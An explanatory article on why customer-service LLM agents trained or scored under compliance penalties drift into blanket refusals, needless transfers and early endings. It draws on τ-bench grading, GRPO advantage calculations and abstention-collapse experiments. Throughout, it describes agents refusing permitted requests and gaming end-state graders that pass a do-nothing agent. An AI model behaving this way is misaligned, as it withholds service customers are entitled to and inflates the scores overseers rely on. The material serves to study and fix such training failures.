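# How service agents satisfy compliance penalties without doing the task: blanket denial, needless transfers and early endings

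## How service agents are trained and graded in simulated dialogues

A customer-service agent is a large language model that answers customers and has access to a business's booking or order database. It looks up records and, where the rules allow, changes them, such as by cancelling a flight or exchanging a delivered shirt. The business that deploys the agent, called the operator, sets these rules in a written operator policy. A request is eligible if the policy allows the agent to fulfil it and ineligible if the policy forbids it. The agent usually has to check the database to tell whether a request is eligible.

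Developers train and test service agents in simulated dialogues, in which a second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer and a program grades the result. If the grading scheme subtracts points for broken rules and gives little credit for finished work, an agent can score well by refusing every request, transferring every case to a human or ending the conversation. None of these actions wrongly changes a record, and each is sometimes correct. Whether a scheme rewards them depends on what the agent can do, what ends a dialogue and what the grading program compares.

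### One cancellation, from request to grade

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests service agents in two settings, a retailer with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The airline's database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent accesses it through 13 tools. Six make write calls, which change the database, and most of the others make read calls, which only look up information.

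In one example dialogue, the user simulator receives an instruction to play Mia Li, a customer who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. She would accept a cancellation and a new booking if a change is impossible, and she uses few words. The agent never sees this instruction. It receives the operator policy, which gives the current time as 15:00 on 15 May 2024. Under the policy, nobody can change a basic economy flight or cancel one more than 24 hours after booking it.

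Mia asks for the change. The agent makes a read call on reservation JK9O19 and learns that it is a basic economy ticket, booked at 18:00 the previous day. The ticket therefore can't be changed, but it can be cancelled because the booking is only 21 hours old. The agent explains this, offers to cancel and rebook, and asks whether to go ahead. Mia tells it just to cancel. The agent makes the write call only after this reply, and the database returns the reservation with the status "cancelled".

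The software does not force the agent to follow the airline's rules. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, prints the full airline policy, which includes a warning that the cancellation tool does not check the cancellation rules. The policy permits a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. If an agent cancels a week-old basic economy ticket against these rules, the call still goes through. The agent must also get an explicit yes from the customer before making any call that changes data. Once the customer has flown any part of the trip, the agent cannot help and must transfer the case to a human.

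Grading starts when the dialogue ends. The main test, an end-state check, compares the final database with the one that the correct write calls would have produced. A second check looks for required facts in the agent's messages. In one retail task, for example, the messages must contain two amounts of money, 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. If Mia's task were only the cancellation, the agent would pass as long as JK9O19 ended up cancelled and nothing else in the database changed, regardless of what the agent said or how many read calls it made.

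This makes grading easy and tolerant of variation, but the final database doesn't show how the agent got there. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn full reward for a write call it made without the customer's consent. An agent that does nothing can also pass a task whose correct outcome is an unchanged database. Barres and colleagues added more kinds of checks in τ²-bench, where a task can also require particular tool calls, a condition such as a working phone connection, or a grader's confirmation that a statement about the dialogue is true. They also added a telecom setting in which the simulated customer has tools and must, for instance, switch off airplane mode when the agent asks.

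Service work calls for consistency, so Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k: the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in three of four trials has a pass^1 of 0.75, a pass^2 of 0.5 and a pass^4 of 0. The more familiar pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, would already be 1 at k = 2. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

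Both the simulated users and the tasks have faults. When Barres and colleagues had people annotate dialogues by hand, they found mistakes by the user simulator in 47% of the airline conversations, and in 13% the mistake made the task impossible to complete. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set reports known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. A small difference between two agents on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) still use this design in *τ^τ-Bench*, where they ask AI systems to build a service agent from a company's records and score the finished agent by the final database and the information it gave the customer.

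### How a dialogue ends

Neither τ-bench nor τ²-bench gives the agent a tool for ending the conversation. In τ-bench, the episode ends when the user simulator writes a stop marker. The τ²-bench simulator writes one of three markers, depending on whether the customer's goal is met, the agent has transferred the customer, or the simulator's instructions contain too little to continue. At each turn, the agent can only send a message or call a tool. It writes the stop marker itself only in a mode without a customer, which Barres and colleagues use to test reasoning separately from conversation.

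The agent still has considerable influence over how the dialogue ends. It controls transfers almost entirely. It calls the transfer tool and sends a fixed sentence telling the customer to hold, and under its guidelines, the simulator should then output the transfer marker. Where developers have set a turn limit, the agent can also use up the turns with needless questions. A normal stop is harder to cause because the simulator is supposed to wait until the goal is met. But the simulator is a language model responding to the agent's messages, so it may stop early if the agent says a confident goodbye.

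In some tests, the agent can end the call with one sentence. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, instructs its simulated caller to hang up when the agent says goodbye or indicates that it cannot fulfil the rest of the request. The caller also hangs up once a transfer has begun, or after at least five consecutive turns without progress.

### From grades to training

The score given to a finished dialogue can also be used to train the agent. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with the τ-bench tasks themselves, using GPT-4o as the customer and limiting dialogues to 30 turns. At the end of each dialogue, the agent received an outcome reward of 1 if it had completed the task correctly and 0 otherwise. They dropped the check on what the agent tells the customer because they found that it interfered with learning to use the tools.

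To learn from these rewards they used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, originated in the DeepSeekMath work on mathematical reasoning. The agent attempts the same task several times, eight in this case. Each complete dialogue is a rollout. GRPO then scores every rollout against the others in its group:

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

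Here R_i is the reward of rollout i and A_i is its advantage. If two of the eight rollouts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the agent's choices in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. Limits on the size of each update keep the model from changing too fast. Zhao and colleagues excluded the customer's words and the database's replies from this step, so the agent learned only from its own output.

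The formula scores each rollout relative to the others in its group, so a rollout only needs to do better than they do, and if all eight get the same reward there is nothing to learn from. It also gives extra weight to groups whose rewards vary little, so when one rollout succeeds and seven fail, the success's advantage rises to about +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this weighting as a bias, though removing it also weakens the signal from rare successes on hard tasks.

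The other property is that every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout shares the same advantage. Suppose the agent cancels Mia's reservation without asking first. The final database is correct, so the reward is 1, and training reinforces the whole dialogue, including the premature write call.

It is uncertain how far the gains from this kind of training carry over to other tasks. Zhao and colleagues trained their largest model first on about 2,000 synthetic dialogues and then with GRPO. Its score rose from 18.5% to 46.5% on the τ-bench airline tasks, which were also its training tasks, but only from 24.8% to 28.3% in the telecom setting of τ²-bench, which supplied no training tasks.

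An outcome reward alone does not teach an agent to ask for consent, and a violation penalty is meant to fill that gap by subtracting reward for each action that breaks the operator policy. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, writes the combination as

r = u − λv,

where u is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, v is the number of tool calls that a rule-checking program would have denied, and λ is the price of each violation. Set λ at 0.5 for illustration. Asking Mia and then cancelling earns 1, and cancelling without asking earns 0.5. Refusing earns 0. Cancelling the wrong reservation without consent earns −0.5, which is worse than refusing. A penalty can thus make inaction the best policy for an agent that often gets things wrong, and Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call the result the inaction trap.

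Yu trains the agent with direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than directly on this number. DPO takes pairs of dialogues and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. In Yu's version, the chosen dialogue completes the task without a violation. The rejected one contains a violation, and Yu cuts it off just after the first forbidden call so that the training signal falls there. For an airline whose policy requires confirmation, the agent might ask before cancelling in the chosen dialogue and cancel without asking in the rejected one. A plain refusal of Mia's cancellation would appear in neither, because it leaves the task unfinished but breaks no rule on tool calls, so the pairs don't directly train the agent against such refusals.

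### The same act, right and wrong

The agent justifiably refuses Mia's first request, telling her that the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. If it also refused the cancellation because basic economy tickets are never refundable, it would be turning away an eligible request. Blanket denial is the habit of refusing all requests, or all requests of a certain kind, whether or not they are eligible. Reflexive escalation means transferring a case to a human when the agent could and should have handled it. Early ending means closing the dialogue before the agent has resolved the request or properly refused it.

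Small changes to the facts of the case turn each of these into correct behaviour.

| What the agent does | When it is a shortcut | When it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to cancel | The booking is 21 hours old, and the agent refuses as it would at any age (blanket denial) | The booking is 30 hours old, and no other ground for cancelling applies |
| Transfers Mia to a human | The agent has read the booking and could cancel it with one call (reflexive escalation) | Mia has already flown the first leg |
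| Says goodbye | Mia has agreed to the cancellation, but the agent has not made the write call (early ending) | The database shows the cancellation, and Mia wants nothing else |

A customer who sees only the messages could not tell a correct refusal from a wrong one. The difference depends on the booking time in the database, so a count of refusals or transfers cannot show by itself whether an agent is taking shortcuts. A single wrong refusal may also be an ordinary mistake. Blanket denial shows up across matched cases, when the agent gives the 21-hour booking and the 30-hour booking the same answer.

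Grading a transfer requires checking what the agent actually did. Under the grading instructions in *MemComposer* (2026), a paper on memory for language-model agents, a transfer is correct if the agent calls the transfer tool and tells the customer, and fake if the agent announces a transfer but never calls the tool. The instructions also label a success a "fake pass" when the outcome matched the target by accident, for example because the agent transferred or abandoned the customer instead of resolving the problem.

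Whether a transfer is needless depends on the operator policy. The *MemComposer* instructions allow a transfer when the customer insists on a supervisor. The airline policy that Barres and colleagues use allows one only if the request is outside what the agent can do, so insistence alone would not be enough. A needless transfer violates that policy, but a penalty that counts only forbidden write calls would miss it.

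## Why a penalty for violations can make inaction the best policy

A penalty that counts only forbidden tool calls never affects an agent that makes no calls. Under the reward r = u − λv, an agent that refuses an eligible request fails the task (u = 0) but commits no counted violation (v = 0), so its reward is always 0. An agent that attempts the request may get more or less than 0, depending on its skill and the penalty λ.

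### The break-even penalty

Let p be the chance that an attempt completes the task, and q the average number of violations in an attempt. An attempt then earns, on average,

p − λq,

which exceeds the refusal's 0 only if λ < p/q. The ratio p/q is the break-even penalty.

Suppose a developer sets λ at 1 and starts with a weak agent whose attempts succeed 30% of the time and contain 0.4 violations on average. An attempt earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the agent does better by refusing. With practice, the same agent might succeed 70% of the time and average 0.1 violations, and an attempt would then earn 0.6.

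| Penalty λ | Attempt by the weak agent (p = 0.3, q = 0.4) | Attempt by the skilled agent (p = 0.7, q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| 5 | −1.70 | 0.20 |
| 10 | −3.70 | −0.30 |
| Break-even | 0.75 | 7 |

The operator may even want the weak agent to refuse. If a wrongly cancelled booking does as much harm as a completed task does good, a business should keep this agent away from its bookings. But training is supposed to turn the weak agent into the skilled one, and that requires the agent to attempt tasks. An agent that has stopped attempting them keeps earning 0 and never learns to earn 0.6.

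Some developers choose penalties at the high end of this table. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes an agent for financial queries with a compliance penalty of 10, set so that one violation outweighs all the other reward a rollout can receive. If a completed task were worth 1, attempting it would have positive expected reward only if success were more than ten times as likely as a violation. The agent first learns from example dialogues, which should raise p and lower q before the penalty applies.

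Most experiments on the break-even point use question answering, where "I don't know" replaces refusal. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0. Every wrong answer counts as one violation, so q = 1 − p and the break-even penalty is p/(1 − p). Equivalently, the model should answer when p > λ/(1 + λ). This is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a classifier should abstain. *TIAR* (2026) points out that under the common scheme of 1, 0 and −1, where λ = 1, the threshold is one half.

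*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested this prediction on grade-school maths problems. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. After 100 training steps with a penalty of 0.25 or 0.8 times the break-even value, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems, compared with 2% before training. After the same number of steps at four times the break-even value, it abstained on at least 99% in both runs.

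The model abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. On these problems p is close to 1, so answering beats abstaining even at this penalty. The model had therefore learned to abstain in general rather than to apply the break-even rule to each problem. In a service agent, this behavior would be blanket denial.

### How GRPO reinforces a refusal

GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group, so it can reward a refusal for being the least bad failure. For example, an agent might attempt an eligible request in two of four rollouts, failing with one violation each time, and refuse it in the other two. With λ = 1, the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0. Their mean is −0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training then makes refusal more likely, even though no rollout completed the task. Without the penalty,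 all four rewards would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

If one of the two attempts had completed the task cleanly, the rewards would be 1, −1, 0 and 0, and the advantages about +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0, so the refusals would not be reinforced. How often refusals are reinforced therefore depends on how often a group contains a success, and a weak agent rarely succeeds.

The average over many groups leads back to the break-even point. Write m for the average reward of an attempt, p − λq, and suppose that k of the n rollouts in a group refuse. By the argument that Bottman and Oblomkov use, subtracting the group mean leaves these expected advantages:

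refusal: −m(n − k)/n

attempt: +mk/n

For the weak agent, m is −0.1. In a group of eight rollouts with two refusals, each refusal has an expected advantage of +0.075 and each attempt has one of −0.025. On average, any group that contains both refusals and attempts trains this agent toward refusal.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Before training, the model answered 38.7% of the questions correctly and 55.3% wrongly, and abstained on the rest, so answering earned less on average than abstaining. Most of the groups of rollouts from which the model could learn about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in such groups an abstention always has a positive advantage. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question.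 All rollouts then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

The main comparison shows a less extreme result. The model trained with the penalty answered 34.9% of the questions correctly and 11.5% incorrectly, and abstained on 53.6%. A model trained without it never abstained, and answered 56.3% correctly and 43.7% incorrectly. The penalty removed most of the errors, but also many of the right answers.

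#### Why a smaller penalty may not help

If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, lowering λ has no effect in a group where every rollout fails. With λ = 0.1, the four rewards become −0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.05, and the advantages are again −1, −1, +1 and +1.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proved a general version of this cancellation for groups in which every rollout fails and one small reward term supplies nearly all the differences. The experiments used agents that do household tasks in a text simulator and earn a small bonus for predicting their next observation. With bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, every agent ended with a success rate of 1% or less. Their predictions became almost perfect because they settled into situations where little happened. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the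 agents did about as well as those trained without the bonus.

A penalty on length has a similar effect. In Juntao Yu (2026), *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, a maths model earned 1 for a right answer and lost up to λ for a long response, so among wrong answers the shortest scored highest. Accuracy started at about 72%. After 40 steps it was 5.5% with λ = 0.1, 8% with λ = 0.3 and zero with λ = 0.5, by which point the λ = 0.5 model's responses had shrunk to a single token. Without the division, the model trained with λ = 0.3 stayed at 71.8% accuracy, though in only one run.

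Neither of these terms was a violation penalty, and both papers also contain penalties that did not cause this damage. Wang's comparison agents lost 0.1 for each invalid action, under the same normalisation, and none of them collapsed. When Juntao Yu penalised wrong answers that lacked the required answer marker, accuracy stayed at 74.5% in a single run. An agent can avoid invalid actions, or add a marker, and still do its task. But the easiest way to avoid a length penalty is to stop before the answer, and the easiest way to avoid a penalty on write calls is to make none. The risk for a service agent therefore depends on how easily it can satisfy the rule while still acting.

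Dropping the division by the standard deviation also doesn't change which responses training favours. In the first example, the advantages become −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5, which still favours the refusals. Dropping it does help by letting λ affect the size of the advantages again. With λ = 0.1, these advantages shrink to 0.05 in size, so groups that contain a success have far more influence on training. But if λ exceeds the break-even penalty, refusing remains the better choice. Bottman and Oblomkov did not divide by the standard deviation, and their model still stopped answering at the highest penalty.

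Once attempts are rare, the division can remove the size of λ from the training signal altogether. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, worked out the case in which a group contains at most one answer. With eight rollouts, the lone answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever λ is. The model behaves as if λ were 1, and the threshold for answering moves to one half. This strengthens a penalty below 1 and weakens a penalty above 1, so under a high penalty the model learns to answer some questions that the rule says to leave alone.

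Even a low penalty can discourage the weak agent from attempting the task. Assume that each of its attempts ends in a clean success (30%), a failure with one violation (40%) or a harmless failure (30%). At λ = 0.1, an attempt earns 0.26 on average, compared with 0 for a refusal. But if only one rollout in a group of eight is an attempt, its expected advantage is 0.3 × 2.65 − 0.4 × 2.65, or about −0.26. Training then discourages attempts even though they earn more on average than refusals. If a developer lowers λ after the agent has nearly stopped acting, the agent may therefore not start acting again.

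### Whether the agent improves before it stops

The break-even penalty changes during training because p and q change. In the maths experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov also tried a penalty 1.25 times the starting break-even value. Abstaining was the better choice at first, but after 100 steps the model still answered 94% of the new problems. At this penalty, answering is better than abstaining once accuracy exceeds about 75%, and the model's accuracy on the training problems it answered passed that level within 40 steps. At four times the starting break-even value, the required accuracy was 90%, and the model reached 77% in one run and 80% in the other before it stopped answering.

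The developers describe this as a race between two effects of training, which makes attempts better but also rarer. To test whether improvement decides the race, they ran a second experiment with logic puzzles. One verdict earned a fixed reward without proof, much as a refusal earns a certain 0. The opposite verdict earned more, but only with a valid justification. At the start, attempting a justification was worth 95% of the fixed reward on average. In a control condition, the developers' program rewarded attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so better justifications earned nothing extra.

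All four runs with the real checker recovered, although in one the model had fallen to attempting only 6% of the test puzzles. All four control runs collapsed. When an attempt was worth only 80% of the fixed reward, none of three runs recovered, even with the real checker. An agent that learns quickly can thus recover under a penalty slightly above break-even, but the margin was narrow here. The model also started with 77% valid attempts on the puzzles, a much better position than the weak service agent's.

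Che and colleagues explain why an agent that loses the race finds it hard to come back. Suppose the model answers with probability

a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)),

where v is an internal score that training adjusts. If an answer is worth m on average, the reward pushes v with a force of a(1 − a)m. When a is one half, the factor a(1 − a) is 0.25. When a is 0.001, it is about 0.001, so even a valuable answer hardly moves the score. Intuitively, the model almost never samples an answer, and so almost never learns what one would earn.

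Many developers add a KL penalty, a term that holds the trained model close to its original version, and might expect it to prevent such a drift. Che and colleagues show that its pull on v contains the same factor:

βa(1 − a)(v − v₀),

where β is the strength of the term and v₀ the original score. The pull fades exactly as the model stops answering. A KL term that measured the difference in the opposite direction would keep some answers alive, but it is not the one in common use.

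A model can learn to abstain on questions it could answer because it uses the same parameters for all questions. If each question had its own score, training with a weak KL term would settle close to Chow's rule on every question. Instead, when answering everything loses points on average across the training set, the push towards abstaining on hard questions also lowers the score on easy ones.

Che and colleagues demonstrated this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of easy trivia questions, which it mostly knew, and hard ones, which it mostly did not. They tracked 500 new easy questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they repeated the training with the reward signal removed from the hard questions only,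 the median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

The usual training curve hides this kind of failure because average reward improves. If a model loses points by answering, its average reward rises towards 0 as it answers less. The weak service agent's average reward would rise from −0.1 to 0 as it stopped doing any work.

Collapse can be temporary. A larger model with 7 billion parameters stopped answering by step 10 and stayed nearly silent for about 6,000 steps, but had largely recovered by step 7,900. Che and colleagues ran this experiment only once. They also chose the mix of questions so that answering all of them would lose points, and the model's first token alone determined whether it answered. A service agent can refuse in its own words after several messages and read calls, which these experiments do not cover.

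### The inaction trap

The inaction trap that Li and Shi describe in *RLVP* is most extreme when there is a penalty but no reward for finished work. Without u in the formula, an attempt earns −λq, which is negative for every positive λ as long as the agent makes any mistakes. The break-even penalty is therefore zero.

They are in favour of penalties, and their argument explains both the attraction and the danger. Let O be the outcome reward, Φ a score for the steps along the way and β its weight. The variance of the total reward within a group, without which GRPO has nothing to learn from, is then

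Var(O + βΦ) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ).

If every rollout fails, O is the same for all of them, so the first and third terms vanish and only the middle term remains. In the example with rewards −1, −1, 0 and 0, all of the variance comes from the violations. A penalty can therefore provide a learning signal in groups where an outcome reward provides none, and such groups are common early in training. Checking for a forbidden action is also usually easier than judging whether an agent is making progress.

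But reward variance measures only how strongly a group of rollouts can change the agent's behavior, not which behavior the agent learns. Suppose two rollouts fail after asking for consent, and two fail and are penalized for skipping it. The agent then learns to ask. If the two unpenalized rollouts were refusals instead, the variance would be the same, but the agent would learn to refuse.

Li and Shi tested the pure penalty with a 30-billion-parameter model that proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof step. They compared five training signals in three runs each. The pure penalty applied to every step that produced an error, with no reward for finished proofs or credit for good steps. Under it, the model ended with essentially zero success in every run, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. All three signals without a penalty kept the model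 working in every run. When they combined the penalty with credit for good steps, two runs collapsed and the third reached full success.

The sweep confirms the limiting case of the formula, but it cannot show where the break-even point is for a service agent whose reward also includes u. It also did not use business rules. The results varied so much between runs that Li and Shi rely only on which signals survived, not on the exact success rates.

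In another experiment, a smaller model was trained on airline tasks in the style of τ-bench. Under general rules about procedure, such as confirming before a call, it collapsed into inaction within a few iterations, because making no risky calls was the surest way to avoid making an unconfirmed one. Training on the outcome reward alone raised the average training reward from 0.09 to 0.50 over 20 iterations. Rules taken from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not cause the collapse, since a correct change needs that information anyway. But on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone.

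This is the most direct evidence for service agents, but it supports only the claim that some penalties cause inaction. The agent could satisfy the rules that led to collapse without helping anyone, and following them did little to help it finish the task. Li and Shi therefore keep the outcome reward as the main incentive and pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.

### When abstaining costs nothing

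An agent can also stop giving answers when its reward contains no violation penalty. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, studied a legal model whose reward measured only how a response looked. The reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length in words (0.3), each measured relative to the original model's responses and capped. The prompt asked for a final line with "Yes" or "No", but the model received no reward for a correct answer and no penalty for leaving the answer out.

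Never committing to an answer is provably optimal under a reward that favors length and citations but doesn't depend on whether the text includes an answer. The proof assumes that the model can write an equally long text with as many citations whether or not it includes the answer line. For any model that sometimes answers, another model could then produce text with the same features but no answer lines, and its reward would be at least as high. If the first model sometimes replies with only "Answer: Yes", it gets a strictly lower reward, because that reply has no citations and is very short.

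The first part of the proof establishes only a tie: a model earns the same reward whether or not it adds an answer after the long text, so the reward gives it no reason to leave the answer out. The strict advantage comes from comparing long non-answers with short answers, which relies on a difference in length that the assumption of equal features sets aside. Sahoo and Shenk note that a limit on response length can break the tie. An answer line then takes up space that could have earned reward, and an answer at the very end may not fit.

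Their experiment had such a limit. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question and tested it on 320 new examples. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 0.900 to 0.109. With missing answers counted as wrong, overall accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072, and it fell in all 16 kinds of question. Meanwhile, the average response grew from 107 to 193 words and the reward kept rising.

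The fall in accuracy came almost entirely from missing answers. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before training. But the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers, and in a smaller test set, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20% (one out of five), so it is unclear whether the model kept its legal ability.

It is also unclear whether the model learned to avoid answering. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and in the second half of training they averaged 250. The reward favored responses even longer than the limit, and the prompt placed the answer last, so some or all of the missing answers may have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this and suggest testing the trained model again with a higher limit. They trained only one model, once. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding appearance can leave responses without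 answers, but weaker evidence that the model adopted abstention as a strategy.

Their proposed remedies include rewarding correct answers and penalizing missing ones. Any positive reward for correctness makes it worthwhile to add a right answer to a given text. But for a short right answer to compete with a long evasive one, the reward would have to exceed roughly 2, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on the appearance reward, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0. Alternatively, they estimate that a penalty of at least 0.5 for giving no answer would suffice. They also recommend asking for the answer first so that the length limit cannot cut it off.

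## Graders that give full marks for doing nothing

In the cases discussed so far, agents refused eligible requests and earned 0. When a request is ineligible, refusing is correct, but an end-state check gives full reward to any agent that leaves the database unchanged, whether or not it refuses. An agent can therefore earn full reward on these tasks by doing nothing, even when the reward includes no penalty for violations.

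### Why silence passes

In the version of Mia Li's case where she booked 30 hours ago, the agent has to refuse to cancel. The correct solution contains no write calls, so the expected database is the same as the initial one. One agent might read the reservation, find the booking time and explain why it cannot cancel. Three others might refuse without looking anything up, transfer Mia to a human, or just say goodbye. In all four cases, the final database matches the expected one. The grading program then searches the agent's messages for required facts, but if the task lists none, this check passes too and all four agents earn a score of 1.

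Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, measured how often an agent that does nothing passes τ-bench tasks. In their example, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and deny the request. But the task requires no particular text, so an agent that ends immediately without saying anything also passes. This do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks (about 7 of 115). An agent built on GPT-4o that tried to help solved about 35% of the airline tasks.

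They also tested an agent that prints all the data it can reach. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. It passed more than an agent that does nothing because the grader for some tasks searches the agent's messages for a short piece of text, such as "4", and ignores everything around it. In the airline setting, the difference was only one task, so an agent that does nothing would pass nearly as many.

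The consistency measure pass^k does not reveal the problem. An agent that never acts gets the same result on every attempt, so its pass^k is 38% for any k. The score of an agent that sometimes fails drops as k grows, so a higher k makes the inactive agent look better by comparison.

Free passes also make an ordinary score hard to interpret. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, measured GPT-5 at 45.3% on the original airline tasks. If it handled all 19 free tasks correctly, it solved only about 12% of the other 31. If it failed all 19, it solved about 73% of the others. In general, with a score S and a share f of tasks that inaction passes, the success rate on the remaining tasks can be as low as

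(S − f)/(1 − f)

and as high as S/(1 − f), or 1 if that is smaller. Neither extreme is likely for GPT-5, but the total alone cannot rule them out.

The problem is more serious in training. Before training on the airline tasks, Zhao and colleagues' largest model scored about half of what it could have earned by staying silent, and the outcome reward did not discourage it from learning to stay silent. Its final score was higher than inaction can earn, so it must have learned to complete some tasks.

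The same flaw exists outside customer service. WebArena tests agents that use websites, and the correct answer to some of its tasks is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading those tasks accepts an empty reply.

### What corrected task sets fix

Some of the free passes came from wrong answer keys. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every airline and retail task by hand and released the corrected set as τ-Bench Verified. In three airline tasks, the original key listed no actions, although the right solutions were a cancellation, a change of flights charged to a particular card, and a new booking. A fourth correction had the opposite effect. The original key for a delayed flight required the agent to send the customer a $150 certificate, but the policy allows this only after a change or cancellation, and the customer wanted neither. The corrected solution consists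 of two read calls, which a do-nothing agent can skip undetected. If none of these four tasks requires particular text, the corrections reduce the do-nothing agent's passes from 19 to 17.

Agents that try to do the work gained far more from the corrections. Errors in the original set capped scores at roughly 70% in the airline setting and 92% in retail. GPT-5's airline score rose from 45.3% to 78.9% on the corrected tasks. Cuadron and colleagues also rewrote vague instructions. In 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks, the simulated customer lacked a detail the answer key depended on, such as which of two credit cards to use.

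Their analysis of failures shows how little an end-state check depends on whether the agent looks things up. For each dialogue, they counted how far the numbers of write calls and other calls differed from those in the reference solution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each additional mismatch in write calls cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for other calls. They take this as evidence that agents fail mainly at write calls, but part of the difference is built into the grader, because a missing read call cannot by itself change the database. They also write that success always requires at least one write call, but their own correction of the delayed-flight task contradicts this.

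Other maintainers also removed or repaired tasks. Princeton HAL offers a 26-task airline subset that excludes tasks whose answer keys had the agent cancel flights against the policy or whose dates had already passed. τ³-bench appeared on 18 March 2026 with corrections from the community, according to Barres. In the announcement, Shi and colleagues credit Amazon's audit and contributors including Anthropic, and say the changes fix wrong expected actions, resolve ambiguities and tighten the evaluation criteria. They report no score for a do-nothing agent. Future AGI, a vendor of evaluation software, counts more than 75 task fixes. It also points out that the original 2024 repository still contains the old tasks, so readers need to know the version to interpret a τ-bench score.

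Better answer keys cannot remove the flaw, because the correct key for a refusal is an unchanged database. The grader has to check for some evidence that the agent handled the case. This could be particular tool calls, which some τ²-bench tasks require. If Mia's task required a read call on her reservation, a silent agent would fail. But Quesma's *Tau²*, a walk-through of the benchmark, notes that a case in which the agent only has to refuse may expect no tool calls. An agent that does nothing would then pass the check. Even a required read call would not catch an agent that looks up every reservation and then refuses regardless of what it finds.

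The grader could instead search the agent's messages for the reason. Plain text matching does this badly, because "refundable" appears in both "your ticket is refundable" and "your ticket is not refundable". Zhu and colleagues list the handling of negation among the points τ-bench leaves open.

A more robust approach is to put the refusal inside a task that also requires work. Sierra, the company that develops the benchmark, describes a banking task in which the agent must carry out several steps and then refuse a claim that contradicts the policy. Skipping a step leaves the database in the wrong final state, so an agent that does nothing fails. An agent could still pass without responding to the final claim, but only if it had completed the earlier steps.

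Sierra also reports that leading models now routinely exceed 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks, far above what an agent could score by doing nothing. Credit for doing nothing therefore matters less for ranking the best models than for training weaker ones.

### A test of 100 tasks

A test might have 60 eligible requests, 30 ineligible ones and 10 cases that the policy requires the agent to transfer. Neither a denial nor a transfer changes the database, so the expected database is unchanged in 40 tasks, and an agent that denies everything scores 40 out of 100.

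Suppose a weak but working agent completes 18 of the 60 eligible requests, correctly refuses 15 of the 30 ineligible ones and correctly transfers 5 of the 10 cases that need it. Its 42 failures on eligible requests consist of 12 refusals, 10 transfers, 5 early endings and 15 wrong write calls. It also grants the other 15 ineligible requests and makes a wrong write call in the other 5 transfer cases. If all these failures end with the wrong database, the agent scores 38, which is lower than the score of an agent that never helps anyone.

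Separate rates show what the total conceals:

- Completion rate on eligible requests: the share of eligible requests that the agent fulfils correctly.
- False-denial rate: the share of eligible requests that the agent refuses.
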